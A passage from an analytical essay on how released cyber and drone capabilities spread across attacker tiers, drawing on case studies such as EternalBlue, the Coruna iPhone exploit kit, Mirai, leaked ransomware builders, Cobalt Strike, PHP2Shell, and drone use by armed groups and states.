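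Both cases suggest that China already had at least some of the leaked tools, as the premise assumes. Buckeye's attacks also changed little after the leak. In 2017 Buckeye, or whoever inherited its tools, used the same exploit tool against targets in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, apparently to steal information as before. Neither case shows that China had EternalBlue. They are also little evidence about North Korea, whose hackers were still installing WannaCry by hand shortly before the leak, so the premise that leading states already have a capability may have been true of China but not of North Korea.

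Researchers may not see everyone who uses such tools. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News it was surprising that Buckeye had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing". Other states may have had copies too.

### The leak or the missing fixes?

Every computer that WannaCry infected through EternalBlue was missing a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Both the poor maintenance and the leak were necessary for the damage. The unpatched computers had been just as vulnerable in April, but no worm had spread through them because the people who had a working exploit weren't using it that way.

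Comparing the early and late versions of WannaCry shows the effect of the exploit, since the attackers and most of the code stayed the same. To see the effect of patching, we can compare places that faced the same worm at the same time. Bossert said some countries were hit harder than others because of the quality of their defences, not the attackers' intentions. Russia, China and parts of the UK suffered badly, and the US much less. He was praising his own government's work, and he admitted that the US also got lucky with the kill switch. Still, a worm that attacks whatever it can reach will do most of its damage where the most machines are unpatched.

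If the fix had been released without the leak, some criminal or state group would probably still have written an exploit for a flaw this valuable. A skilled programmer can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. The leak therefore saved skilled attackers some months of work at most, while less skilled ones might have waited until somebody published a usable exploit. This pattern fits the argument's prediction for *access*. But so many computers still lacked the fix that a few months were enough for WannaCry and NotPetya, and the Lazarus Group needed only a brief advantage to do enormous damage.

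A leaked exploit is most useful before people install the fix, and capable attackers can use it soonest. WannaCry came four weeks after the leak, and NotPetya came after ten and a half weeks. Large cryptocurrency mining operations and other criminal uses continued for years on machines that nobody updated.

### Coruna, an exploit kit that passed from spies to thieves

More recently, a capability moved down the tiers without a public leak. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits in five complete "chains", each of which takes over a phone when its user opens a malicious web page. Google found three groups using the kit during 2025.

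| When Google saw it | Who was using it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a commercial surveillance company | A few selected targets |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | A group in China that wanted money | Anybody with a vulnerable iPhone who opened one of many fake finance websites |

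The Coruna kit probably began as a US government tool, though the government has not confirmed this. In Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026), Rocky Cole, co-founder of the mobile security company iVerify, called a US origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of the US contractor L3Harris said its hacking division, Trenchant, developed at least part of Coruna. The Russian security company Kaspersky concluded that Coruna was an updated version of the framework used in Operation Triangulation, an earlier iPhone spying campaign that Russia blamed on the NSA.

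Google could not establish how the kit got from one user to the next, but suspected a market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. In one such sale, Peter Williams, a former general manager at Trenchant, pleaded guilty to selling at least eight of the company's exploits to a Russian broker. He was sentenced to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department. The US Treasury has sanctioned the broker Operation Zero, which it accuses of reselling eight stolen American tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026).

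The Chinese group used the kit far more widely than the spies had. iVerify counted at least 42,000 affected devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026). The group replaced the spyware with code that searches for bank details and steals from 18 cryptocurrency apps. It was not especially careful and once put a test version of the kit online, which let Google read the exploits' internal names. But it ran dozens of websites and maintained its own malware, so it looks like a middle-band group.

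As with EternalBlue, most of the kit's value to criminals came from devices that hadn't been updated. Coruna works only on iPhone software released up to December 2023, two years before Google found the criminal websites. An intelligence agency that wants one minister's messages has little use for an exploit that fails if he has updated his phone, but a thief can empty the wallet of anyone who hasn't. An old exploit may therefore lose most of its value to a state while remaining very valuable to a criminal, which helps explain why someone would sell it on.

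### The three predictions

The evidence for a wave of new low-tier attackers is thin. Nearly all the identified users of EternalBlue and Coruna were already active as state hackers, spies or organised criminals. But investigators mostly write about large campaigns, and an amateur who used EternalBlue to break into one small company would probably never appear in a report. DarkSword, another set of iPhone exploits, may be a better test. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups used it from November 2025. TechNadu's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Kit Newer Version Leaks on GitHub* reports that somebody has since posted a newer version on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and that researchers warn it takes no special expertise to use. If the prediction of new low-tier attackers is right, people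 with no history of hacking phones should start to appear among its users.

DarkSword did not work equally well even for all of its earlier users. One group, which targeted people in Saudi Arabia, set it up so that some phones received an exploit for the wrong software version. Customers of a Turkish surveillance company had a version of DarkSword that picked the right exploit. Having a finished exploit did not guarantee a working attack, and amateurs will presumably make more such mistakes.

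Buckeye fits the prediction that states would change their operations little, but the Lazarus Group does not, and the suspected Russian group that used Coruna seems not to either. By December 2025 that group had begun attacking visitors to Ukrainian websites with DarkSword, its second campaign in a row using exploits that other groups were also using. It may have been saving equally good exploits for more important targets. But its repeated use of acquired tools is at least some evidence that even well-resourced states gain from them, if only by saving money.

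The prediction that the low band would do most of the harm is clearly wrong for EternalBlue. Smominru infected more computers than WannaCry, but there is no sign that it did comparable damage, and NotPetya's three named victims alone lost hundreds of times what the miners earned. This compares losses with earnings, and a victim can lose much more than a criminal makes, but the gap is too large for that to reverse the result. The attackers' aims explain much of the difference in harm, because a miner earns money only while the victim's computer keeps running, whereas NotPetya's makers built it to destroy.

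## Who benefited when criminal malware and attack tools became public?

Nearly all the known users of leaked state exploits were experienced attackers. Tools that criminals write for one another should help beginners more, because many come with a control panel, written instructions and customer support. If releases mainly help low-skilled attackers, that should be easiest to see with these tools.

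### How a tool moves down the tiers

A skilled programmer usually writes the tool for himself or a small group. Then he sells it, or a partner leaks it, and other programmers get the code. Some of them improve it, add a manual and rent it out by the month, so a customer with money and a target may need little technical skill to use it.

In ransomware-as-a-service, developers write the program that encrypts a victim's files and run the websites where victims pay and where the gang publishes stolen data. "Affiliates" carry out the attacks. Many of them buy access to a company's network from an "initial access broker", a specialist who breaks in or steals passwords and sells the access. This division of labor lets people take part in attacks even though few of them could run the whole operation alone.

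According to US prosecutors, the developer of LockBit, for several years one of the largest ransomware services, took 20 percent of each ransom. The other 80 percent went to the affiliates who carried out the attack using software they had not written. Developers can accept a smaller share partly because they can collect from many attacks at once at little extra cost. But the split also suggests that people who can break into a company and extort it are scarcer than ransomware.

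Many affiliates made no money even with rented software. The UK's National Crime Agency, which seized LockBit's systems in February 2024, identified 194 affiliates. Of these, 148 had built attacks and 119 had begun negotiating with a victim, but 39 of those 119 seem never to have received a ransom. At most 80 of the 194, or 41 percent, made any money. Unpaid attacks could still do damage, since the victim's files stayed encrypted.

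### Zeus

Zeus was a banking trojan that its author sold to other criminals for several thousand dollars a kit. In May 2011 its source code became public, and anybody could download it for free.

A beginner can do little with source code, but programmers used the leaked code to make new products. Citadel was one of the most successful. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in *'Citadel' Trojan Touts Trouble-Ticket System* (2012) that its developers charged $2,399 plus $125 a month, and let customers report bugs and vote on new features. The Justice Department later cited industry estimates that Citadel and similar botnets (networks of hijacked computers under one controller) had infected about 11 million computers and caused more than $500 million in losses. Low-skilled criminals therefore gained from the leak mostly by buying products that others had built from the code.

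Zeus's author stayed ahead even though others could get his old code for free. He built a private version called Gameover Zeus for a small group of partners, and the FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses. That is less than the estimate for Citadel, but far fewer people shared the proceeds.

### Mirai

The operators of the Mirai botnet hijacked cameras, home routers and similar devices and used them to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The first version broke into devices by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Its main author, Paras Jha, was a university student with a history of hacking related to computer games. He and his partners had the resources of amateurs or individual professionals on RAND's scale. So when Jha published the code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016, the capability spread mostly to attackers with similar resources.

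*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked Mirai infections over seven months. Mirai took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then settled at between 200,000 and 300,000. The botnet peaked at 600,000 devices at the end of November 2016, and about 100,000 remained by the end of February 2017, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

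Many new operators appeared after the release. Elie Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* describes 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure, though some probably belonged to the same people. Very few operators grew a botnet large enough to take down a major website, partly because they were competing for the same badly protected devices.

Mirai infections peaked when Daniel Kaye, who already sold hacking services online, improved the code by adding an exploit for home routers. In late November his version knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline. He had not meant to break them, and told a court that he only wanted to control them quietly. Kaye also admitted that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitors. One of them, Lonestar Cell, suffered 616 Mirai attacks.

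Mirai is the best example so far of a release that helped the low band do serious harm. On 21 October 2016, three weeks after the code came out, one of the new botnets attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. Users lost access to Netflix, Twitter, PayPal and many other sites. Bursztein thinks the attackers were only after gaming platforms, because the botnet's other targets were all related to games. Some of the largest botnets belonged at least partly to "booter" services, which attack websites for anyone who pays.

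Running a copy of Mirai still took work. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* recorded 300 million break-in attempts on 7,500 decoy devices and found that Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators stopped seeding new infections.

### The leaked ransomware builders

Between 2021 and 2022 three large ransomware gangs lost control of their software, apparently because of insiders or people close to them.

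| Ransomware | How it became public | Some later users |
|---|---|---|
| Babuk | A builder surfaced in June 2021, and a supposed member posted the source code that September | Several newer ransomware gangs |
| Conti | Somebody opposed to the gang's support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine posted its chats and code in early 2022 | NB65, hackers who attacked Russian organisations, and LockBit, which based one version on it |
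| LockBit 3.0 | An angry developer apparently posted the builder in September 2022 | A rival gang called Bl00dy, and many unidentified attackers |

A builder is a program that produces a finished copy of the ransomware from settings the user chooses, so using one requires no programming. Source code takes more skill to use but allows more changes. The security company SentinelOne found ten ransomware families that had used Babuk's source code to attack VMware servers, which run many virtual computers. Adapting the code for that purpose required programming skill.

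LockBit's leaked builders seem to have reached less careful people. In 2023 Kaspersky examined 396 LockBit samples and found that 312 came from these builders. Most kept the default settings or changed very little, which Kaspersky took as a sign that their makers were lazy or in a hurry. In 77 samples the ransom note did not mention LockBit, so people outside the gang were probably using them.

An experienced affiliate could use the leaked builder to stop paying LockBit its 20 percent. A beginner got a program for encrypting files, but still needed a way into a company and a way to collect and launder the money. Conti's leaked chats describe a business with salaried staff, managers and recruiters, which nobody could get by downloading its code. Beginners could rent ransomware before the leaks, so the leaks mattered most to people whom the rental services would not accept or who didn't want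 to share the ransom.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that security testers use to imitate an intruder inside a network. Its makers vet customers and charge thousands of dollars a year, but attackers removed the licence check and passed copies around.

The top band of attackers clearly used Cobalt Strike after its release. Microsoft said in 2023 that it had seen hackers acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies. Russian intelligence also used a customised version in the 2020 SolarWinds operation, which broke into several US government agencies. These states could certainly have written something similar, so they probably gained little beyond saved effort and some cover. State-linked hackers may now be doing the same with AI tools. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that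 US officials believe intruders used an AI framework called ARTEX against the CIA and FBI.

Ransomware crews gained more. Cobalt Strike helps an intruder who has already broken in to control machines and spread through the network, so it suits attackers who know what to do once inside. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of the tool rose by 161 percent from 2019 to 2020, by which time ordinary cybercriminals were using it more than spies were. Microsoft linked ransomware associated with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

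Cobalt Strike is also a rare case where defenders partly reversed a release. Microsoft and Fortra, the tool's owner, got a US court order in 2023 to take down servers running cracked copies, and police in several countries later helped. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen 80 percent in two years. But attackers can use other tools. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* describes a criminal group that attacks web servers with Metasploit and other free testing tools. Attacks therefore probably fell by less than the number of Cobalt Strike copies did.

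### What happens after a flaw becomes public

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Attackers had used these flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, mostly against few targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks on each flaw rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

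This is some evidence that publication helps attackers who could not find the flaws themselves. But a 100,000-fold rise is less surprising when it starts from a handful of attacks. The data also count attacks rather than attackers, so a few busy groups could account for much of the rise.

Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams explain in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2022) why many attackers ignore new flaws. Writing a reliable exploit takes a lot of work up front, and criminals who attack at random already have old exploits that work on plenty of machines. The model predicts that mass attackers will usually use one flaw per version of a program, prefer easy flaws and be slow to adopt new ones. Data on about two million attack signatures supported all three predictions.

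Suppose a criminal has an old exploit that works on 100,000 machines, and each machine earns him $1. A new flaw affects 120,000 machines, but his old exploit already works on 90,000 of them. A new exploit would earn him only $30,000 more, so he will wait if it costs $50,000 to develop. A spy who wants a particular server among the other 30,000 may pay for the new exploit at once. If somebody then posts a working exploit for free, the cost falls to almost nothing and the criminal adopts it too. Which tier of attackers a disclosure helps can therefore depend on whether it includes usable code.

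Old flaws remain popular with attackers. F5's *Analyzing React2Shell Threat Actors* reports that attackers were still widely exploiting a flaw from 2017 while exploitation of a major new one was spreading. State hackers also reuse old flaws and evidently still find plenty of unpatched targets. The FBI's October 2026 advisory, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools*, lists flaws catalogued between 2014 and 2023 that hackers linked to the Chinese government were using to steal data.

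The fastest attackers have become much faster. The security company Mandiant estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found that about 29 percent of the flaws it added in 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they were disclosed, up from about 24 percent in 2024. These figures cover only flaws that somebody exploited, so most attackers may still ignore most flaws.

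In 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in the online shop software Magento within hours of its disclosure, according to MacDonald's *Magento PolyShell*. The same year, a flaw was disclosed in cPanel, which people use to manage websites. MacDonald's *Field Notes* reports that somebody had been quietly probing servers for 17 days before the maker disclosed it. Afterwards, more than 2,000 internet addresses took part in automated attacks, some of which installed ransomware or cryptocurrency miners, according to QiAnXin XLab's *Threat Actor Mr_Rot13 Actively Exploits CVE-2026-41940 for Backdoor Deployment*. Bilge and Dumitras found the same pattern, in which a few attackers use a flaw quietly before many others do.

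### PHP2Shell

The PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026 could have attracted the most attackers of all, because PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. Researchers had found several bugs in it in 2024 but left them unfixed because they thought nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, wrote working exploits. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts how the PHP Foundation then gave defenders a head start, spending months getting fixes to the biggest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on 21 October.

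Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes came out, though Whittaker judges that the secrecy largely held. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October. Some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

After the fixes, attackers made a great many attempts, but very few succeeded. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that on 22 October the internet company Cloudflare was counting millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no break-in. The next day, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that operators of a Mirai botnet were also trying, ten years after Jha published Mirai's code. They had no confirmed success either. By 26 October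 attacks had worked on a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

The failures continued for at least a few more days. By 28 October the decoy servers in GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses, of which two succeeded, both from the same address. Many of the decoys may not have been vulnerable, so this is not a true success rate, but it suggests that most of the attackers had no working exploit. As far as the security analyst Adrian Sanabria could tell, none of the publicly available exploits worked, and the two companies with working ones, Calif and Trail of Bits, had not released them.

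*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a much more successful campaign, which the security company Dream attributes to a Chinese actor. The attackers listed about 19,000 firewalls (devices that protect the edge of a network), cut the list to 240 in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of these, they only left themselves a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to a network affiliated with the US government. Dream thinks the attackers developed their exploit independently and tailored it to that type of firewall.

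Other reports of state activity are weaker. The security company CYFIRMA described suspected North Korean hackers scanning 216 servers, but scanning alone does not show that they broke in. Palo Alto Networks said attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency, but later withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how they got in, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

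The danger continued after October. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related flaw on 23 November. But by 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted, which suggests that criminals had not been breaking into websites en masse.

React2Shell, a 2025 flaw in the web software React, was much easier to exploit than PHP2Shell, and working exploit code appeared online within days. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a single operation that used AI tools to scan millions of targets and exploited the flaw more than 900 times. With PHP2Shell, the public got the news and the fixes but no working exploit, and the attackers who benefited were those who could write their own. Early access for the big web hosts also helped, so the difficulty of the exploit does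 not fully explain the difference.

### Many copies, few skilled operators

In these cases, the middle band and the more capable professionals just below it gained the most. They turned Zeus into Citadel, adapted Babuk for new targets, and used Cobalt Strike to move through hospital networks. States gained convenience and some help in hiding their role, and PHP2Shell gave at least one highly capable group a brief opportunity. Amateurs were probably the largest group to benefit, but Mirai is the only one of the four tools with which they clearly did great harm.

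Turning Mirai's code into attacks took little work because its operators could attack websites without first breaking into them, and could use devices that almost nobody protected. Most criminal tools do only one part of the job. Anybody can copy ransomware in seconds, but finding a way into a company, negotiating and laundering the ransom take as much work as before. A service can do some of this for a beginner, but it charges for it, and LockBit's failed affiliates show that even a good service can't do everything.

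Antivirus companies can also download published code and learn to recognise it, so a copy with default settings soon becomes easy to detect. Attackers have to keep changing the code to avoid detection, and those who can do that were often capable attackers already. The rest are left with an old tool and the least protected victims, whom many other attackers are also trying to rob.

In Commey's formula, a leaked ransomware builder has a low *q* for an amateur because he can do little with it. His λ is also higher than the original argument assumes, because criminals will rent him something similar. Both reduce his gain. He gains much more from a release that removes most of the work and that he could not have rented elsewhere, which is roughly what Mirai provided to people who wanted to knock websites offline.

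## Who gained most from cheap drones?

A consumer drone takes even less preparation to use than Mirai did. Anyone can buy one with a camera already attached and fly it the same day. States had drones long before these models went on sale. The US has used armed ones since 2001, and Colombia's air force was flying reconnaissance drones in 2005, 13 years before the first reports of the country's armed groups using them. Cheap quadcopters then gave groups without aircraft a way to watch their enemies from above and drop small bombs on them. If releasing a capability that states already have mainly helps attackers with few resources, we should see that pattern with drones.

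RAND's levels describe cyber operations, so the three bands apply only loosely to drones. The low band covers lone individuals and small gangs, the middle band covers most cartels, guerrillas and jihadist groups, and the top band covers states.

### The Islamic State

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, first killed with a drone in October 2016, when a bomb hidden inside one killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. Within months the group was dropping grenades and small bombs from modified quadcopters. According to Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018), these bombings peaked at between 60 and more than 100 a month in spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul. The head of US special operations recalled a day when 70 drones nearly stopped the Iraqi advance and the troops below had only small arms to fire at them.

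The technology was simple, and Rassler repeats a description of the bomb-dropping device as something a "sophisticated high schooler could put together", but using the technology on this scale took an organisation. The Islamic State bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, sometimes through front companies run by two Bangladeshi brothers. It took over factories, centralised its weapons production, and gave drone pilots a four-page form with pre-flight and post-flight checklists. Forms from 2015 already had a box for bombing missions, so the group had been planning drone bombings for at least a year before its first drone kill.

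Military officials believed that the drone bombs killed somewhat more than a dozen people in total. The bombs injured many more, and a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital was treating at least ten victims a day. The group also used drones to guide suicide car bombers and to correct the aim of its mortars. These uses may have done more harm than the drone bombs, but the death toll above does not include them.

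Reported drone sightings had fallen to seven in September 2017. Quadcopters were as easy to buy as in spring, and the Islamic State still knew how to modify them, but it had lost Mosul and was losing the rest of its territory. Countermeasures may explain part of the decline. The US-led coalition tried to stop commercial drones from flying over Mosul, though the group reportedly found ways around this. Still, the programme's collapse suggests that the group's gain from drones depended as much on its territory, factories and staff as on the drones themselves.

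### Cartels, guerrillas and jihadists since then

*What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by ACLED, which tracks political violence, counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. That is far more new users than anyone has documented for the leaked state exploits. But most of these insurgents, militias and gangs were presumably violent already, so drones gave existing attackers a new way to attack. The count also leaves out lone individuals.

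Colombia's defence ministry counted 61 effective drone attacks in 2024 and 333 in 2025, according to *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a paper by UNMAS, the UN's mine-clearance service. ACLED's figures, reported by The Guardian, are lower but also rose steeply, from 38 to 149. The armed groups started with an advantage because former guerrillas had decades of experience with explosives. UNMAS thinks the groups mainly want to control drug-trafficking and illegal mining routes rather than defeat the army.

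The damage done by the Colombian drones is harder to measure. UNMAS says drones caused military casualties to double, from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025. This can't be right as it stands, because the ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, so the totals must include other causes. The drones have certainly been expensive for the government, which is planning an anti-drone system estimated to cost $1.69 billion.

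Mexican criminal groups have killed few people with drones. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) reports that NCITE, a US research centre, counted 221 attacks from 2021 to 2025, 27 of which were fatal and killed 77 people in total. Mexico has more than 20,000 homicides a year. Cartels already had many ways to kill people, so drones added little to their ability to do so. They may have gained more from using drones for surveillance and intimidation. Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* cites an analyst who says that in parts of Mexico any buzzing sound puts people on edge.

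Groups in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, started with less. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) records 245 drone incidents in seven West and Central African countries between September 2023 and July 2026. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, carried out the most. It mainly drops improvised bombs from drones it can reuse, and it has shown no new technique for over a year.

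The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, attacks less often but more skilfully. In March 2026 it sent about 25 drones against an army camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that its 18 pilots needed about 8,600 hours of training, or nearly 480 hours each, and about 180 practice drones. They based these figures on Ukrainian training data adjusted for local conditions, and nobody observed the FLA's preparations. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down most of the first wave, and satellite images showed no major damage.

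Lyammouri and Milnes think these groups are now limited more by their supply of drones than by their skill. When the FLA and JNIM attacked several Malian cities in April 2026, the FLA's footage from Kidal showed only four drone strikes. To attack on a much larger scale, the groups would need an industry or a state sponsor.

Iran sponsors the Houthis in Yemen. In July 2024 one of their drones flew roughly 2,000 kilometres and killed a man in Tel Aviv. By contrast, the drones that Colombian groups fly usually have a range of four to eight kilometres, according to UNMAS. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa. The best-known users there are the Houthis and Hamas, which Iran also supports. Much of what looks like small groups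 gaining from consumer technology may therefore be a state arming its allies. This help can also reach other groups. ADF Magazine reports that two jihadist groups in Somalia are working with the Houthis to develop their own drones.

### What states did with cheap drones

To show what the Sahel's armed groups lack, Lyammouri and Milnes cite an estimate that Ukraine built 2.2 million drones in 2024. That is about 250 an hour, roughly the number of drone incidents they found in the Sahel in almost three years. A single incident can involve several drones, and Ukraine uses many of its own for reconnaissance, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap.

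Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine also rose, by 150 percent in 2025, and it now regularly launches hundreds of drones in a night, according to ACLED figures in The Kyiv Independent. Many of these are long-range weapons from military factories rather than adapted consumer models, so Russia's total drone use overstates how much it has gained from consumer technology.

States gained so much from cheap drones because the drones they already had cost millions of dollars each, and no army could afford to lose those by the thousand. Early in the war, volunteers on both sides bought consumer quadcopters for soldiers. The two governments later paid for factories, trained pilots and set up specialised units, which turned a useful gadget into a weapon that could attack single vehicles and even single soldiers along an entire front. Commey's all-or-nothing formula would not capture any of this gain.

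Organisation also made small drones useful against much more valuable targets. In June 2025, after a year and a half of planning, Ukraine's security service attacked strategic bombers at their bases in Russia with drones it had smuggled into the country. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* puts the number destroyed in the tens, though other estimates are lower. Even by the lower estimates, the attack did far more damage than any cartel has done with drones.

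The gains of Ukraine and Russia partly cancel out, because each army can now kill more of the other's soldiers. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, argued that drones would not decide who won the war. Both states could still have gained an enormous capacity for destruction. A tier's gain in capability can therefore be much larger than any one member's advantage over its rivals.

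Even a poor, weak state can gain more from cheap drones than criminals do. Haiti's government is one of the weakest in the world, yet Amaya cites a Human Rights Watch finding that its security forces killed at least 1,243 people in drone strikes between March 2025 and January 2026. Most were suspected gang members, but at least 17 were children. The strikes killed about 16 times as many people in under 11 months as Mexican criminal groups killed with drones in five years. Haiti's gangs live among the population of a crowded capital, so each strike could kill many people, and the number of deaths doesn't show whether the strikes succeeded.

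Small groups may have gained most relative to what they had before, since many had no air power. States gained far more in absolute terms and did most of the additional killing.

### Why scholars disagree about drones

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a security scholar, gives the best-known argument that technologies like drones empower small groups. In *Power to the People* (2019), she distinguishes closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which governments can keep to themselves, from open ones that anyone can buy, copy and adapt. Her examples of open technologies include dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle, which spread to insurgents and terrorists around the world. The rapid spread of drones supports her argument. Lyammouri and Milnes found that in the Sahel, the delay between one group adopting a technique and another doing the same has shrunk to as little as two months.

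In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out his adoption-capacity theory, arguing that the spread of an innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Using a few quadcopters takes little money or organisational change. A drone force that attacks every day needs pilots, instructors, workshops and a steady supply of replacements, which is why the Islamic State's bureaucracy mattered and why the FLA cannot match Ukraine's output.

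Under Horowitz's theory, however, states do not always have the advantage. Suicide bombing is cheap, but some established militant groups found it hard to adopt because it did not suit their existing methods. Newer groups had fewer habits to change. A young insurgent group might adopt drones faster than an old army with a powerful air force, though the army can overtake the group once it commits money and staff to drones.

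The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli were more sceptical that drones would spread at all. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) examined advanced military drones and found that even the US, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. Building them takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country can't easily borrow from other industries. This is strong evidence about advanced military aircraft, but it applies much less to quadcopters, because a group can buy them ready-made. The article's conclusion that fears about the spread of drone warfare were "significantly exaggerated" looks too broad now that hundreds of armed groups have used drones.

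*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022) argues that how much an attacker gains from drones depends on the defender. Its best evidence is the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan's drones destroyed dozens of Armenian air-defence systems. Defenders in Libya and Syria had shot down some of the same models. Armenia's defences were mostly obsolete Soviet designs that shared little data with one another, and Azerbaijan flew old remote-controlled planes as bait to expose them. When Armenia brought in newer Russian equipment late in the war, the drones became less effective.

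Azerbaijan was also the stronger side. It spent more than three times as much on defence as Armenia in 2020, and Turkey supplied drones, electronic warfare units and experienced personnel. Calcara and colleagues conclude that drones favoured the side that was already stronger. They studied aircraft weighing more than 600 kilograms, but their point about defences applies to small drones too. In the Sahel, defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 incidents, and even modest groups had a chance against the worst-defended sites. Gao was an exception, and the FLA's most ambitious attack did little damage there.

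These arguments are more compatible than they seem. Cronin is right that small groups can now get drones easily, and Horowitz explains why few of them can use drones on a large scale. Calcara and colleagues add that even a skilled force may achieve little against a good defence. Horowitz's point matters most in judging who gained most, because states and small groups differ much more in how many attacks they can sustain than in their ability to buy drones.

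### Where the comparison with software fails

Someone has to buy, ship and fly each drone, while code and AI model weights can spread without any of these steps. The last column of the table shows which attackers each difference helps when the capability is software instead of a drone.

| | Drones | Code and model weights | Who benefits from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making another copy | Takes parts, money and factory time | Costs almost nothing | Attackers with little money |
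| Using it again | Many attacks destroy the drone | The same copy can attack many targets | Attackers with little money |
| Reaching the target | A small drone's pilot usually has to be nearby | An attacker can be in another country | Small groups with no presence near the target |
| Cutting off supply | Police can seize shipments and arrest buyers | Nobody can recall downloaded copies | Attackers whom police could otherwise have stopped |
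| Defending | Each site needs its own equipment | One fix can protect everyone who installs it | Attackers who can find new flaws or change their code |

The biggest difference between drones and software is that software is easy to copy. Ukraine's lead over the FLA comes largely from having millions of drones, but a government with a million copies of an exploit is hardly better off than a criminal with one. The drone cases therefore overstate how much more states would gain than smaller attackers from a software release. They overstate it less for the largest AI models, because running those at scale takes a lot of computing power.

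The difference in supply matters less than it appears. In December 2015 an airstrike killed one of the two brothers who had been buying equipment for the Islamic State, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested some of their associates. The group's drone campaign still peaked more than a year later, probably because it had other suppliers. Because consumer drones are so widely available, police can delay a determined buyer but rarely stop him.

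Defence is the one difference between software and drones that can hurt weak attackers. A software maker can send a fix to millions of users at once, while an army has to buy and staff counter-drone equipment for every base. As with old malware, such fixes leave amateurs with only the least protected victims.

The need for skill and organisation carries over better from drones to software. Having quadcopters didn't give JNIM pilots as well trained as the FLA's, and leaked ransomware didn't give beginners a way to break into a company's network. AI agents that do some of the skilled work may be an exception.

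## How much does AI help novices compared with experts in controlled tests?

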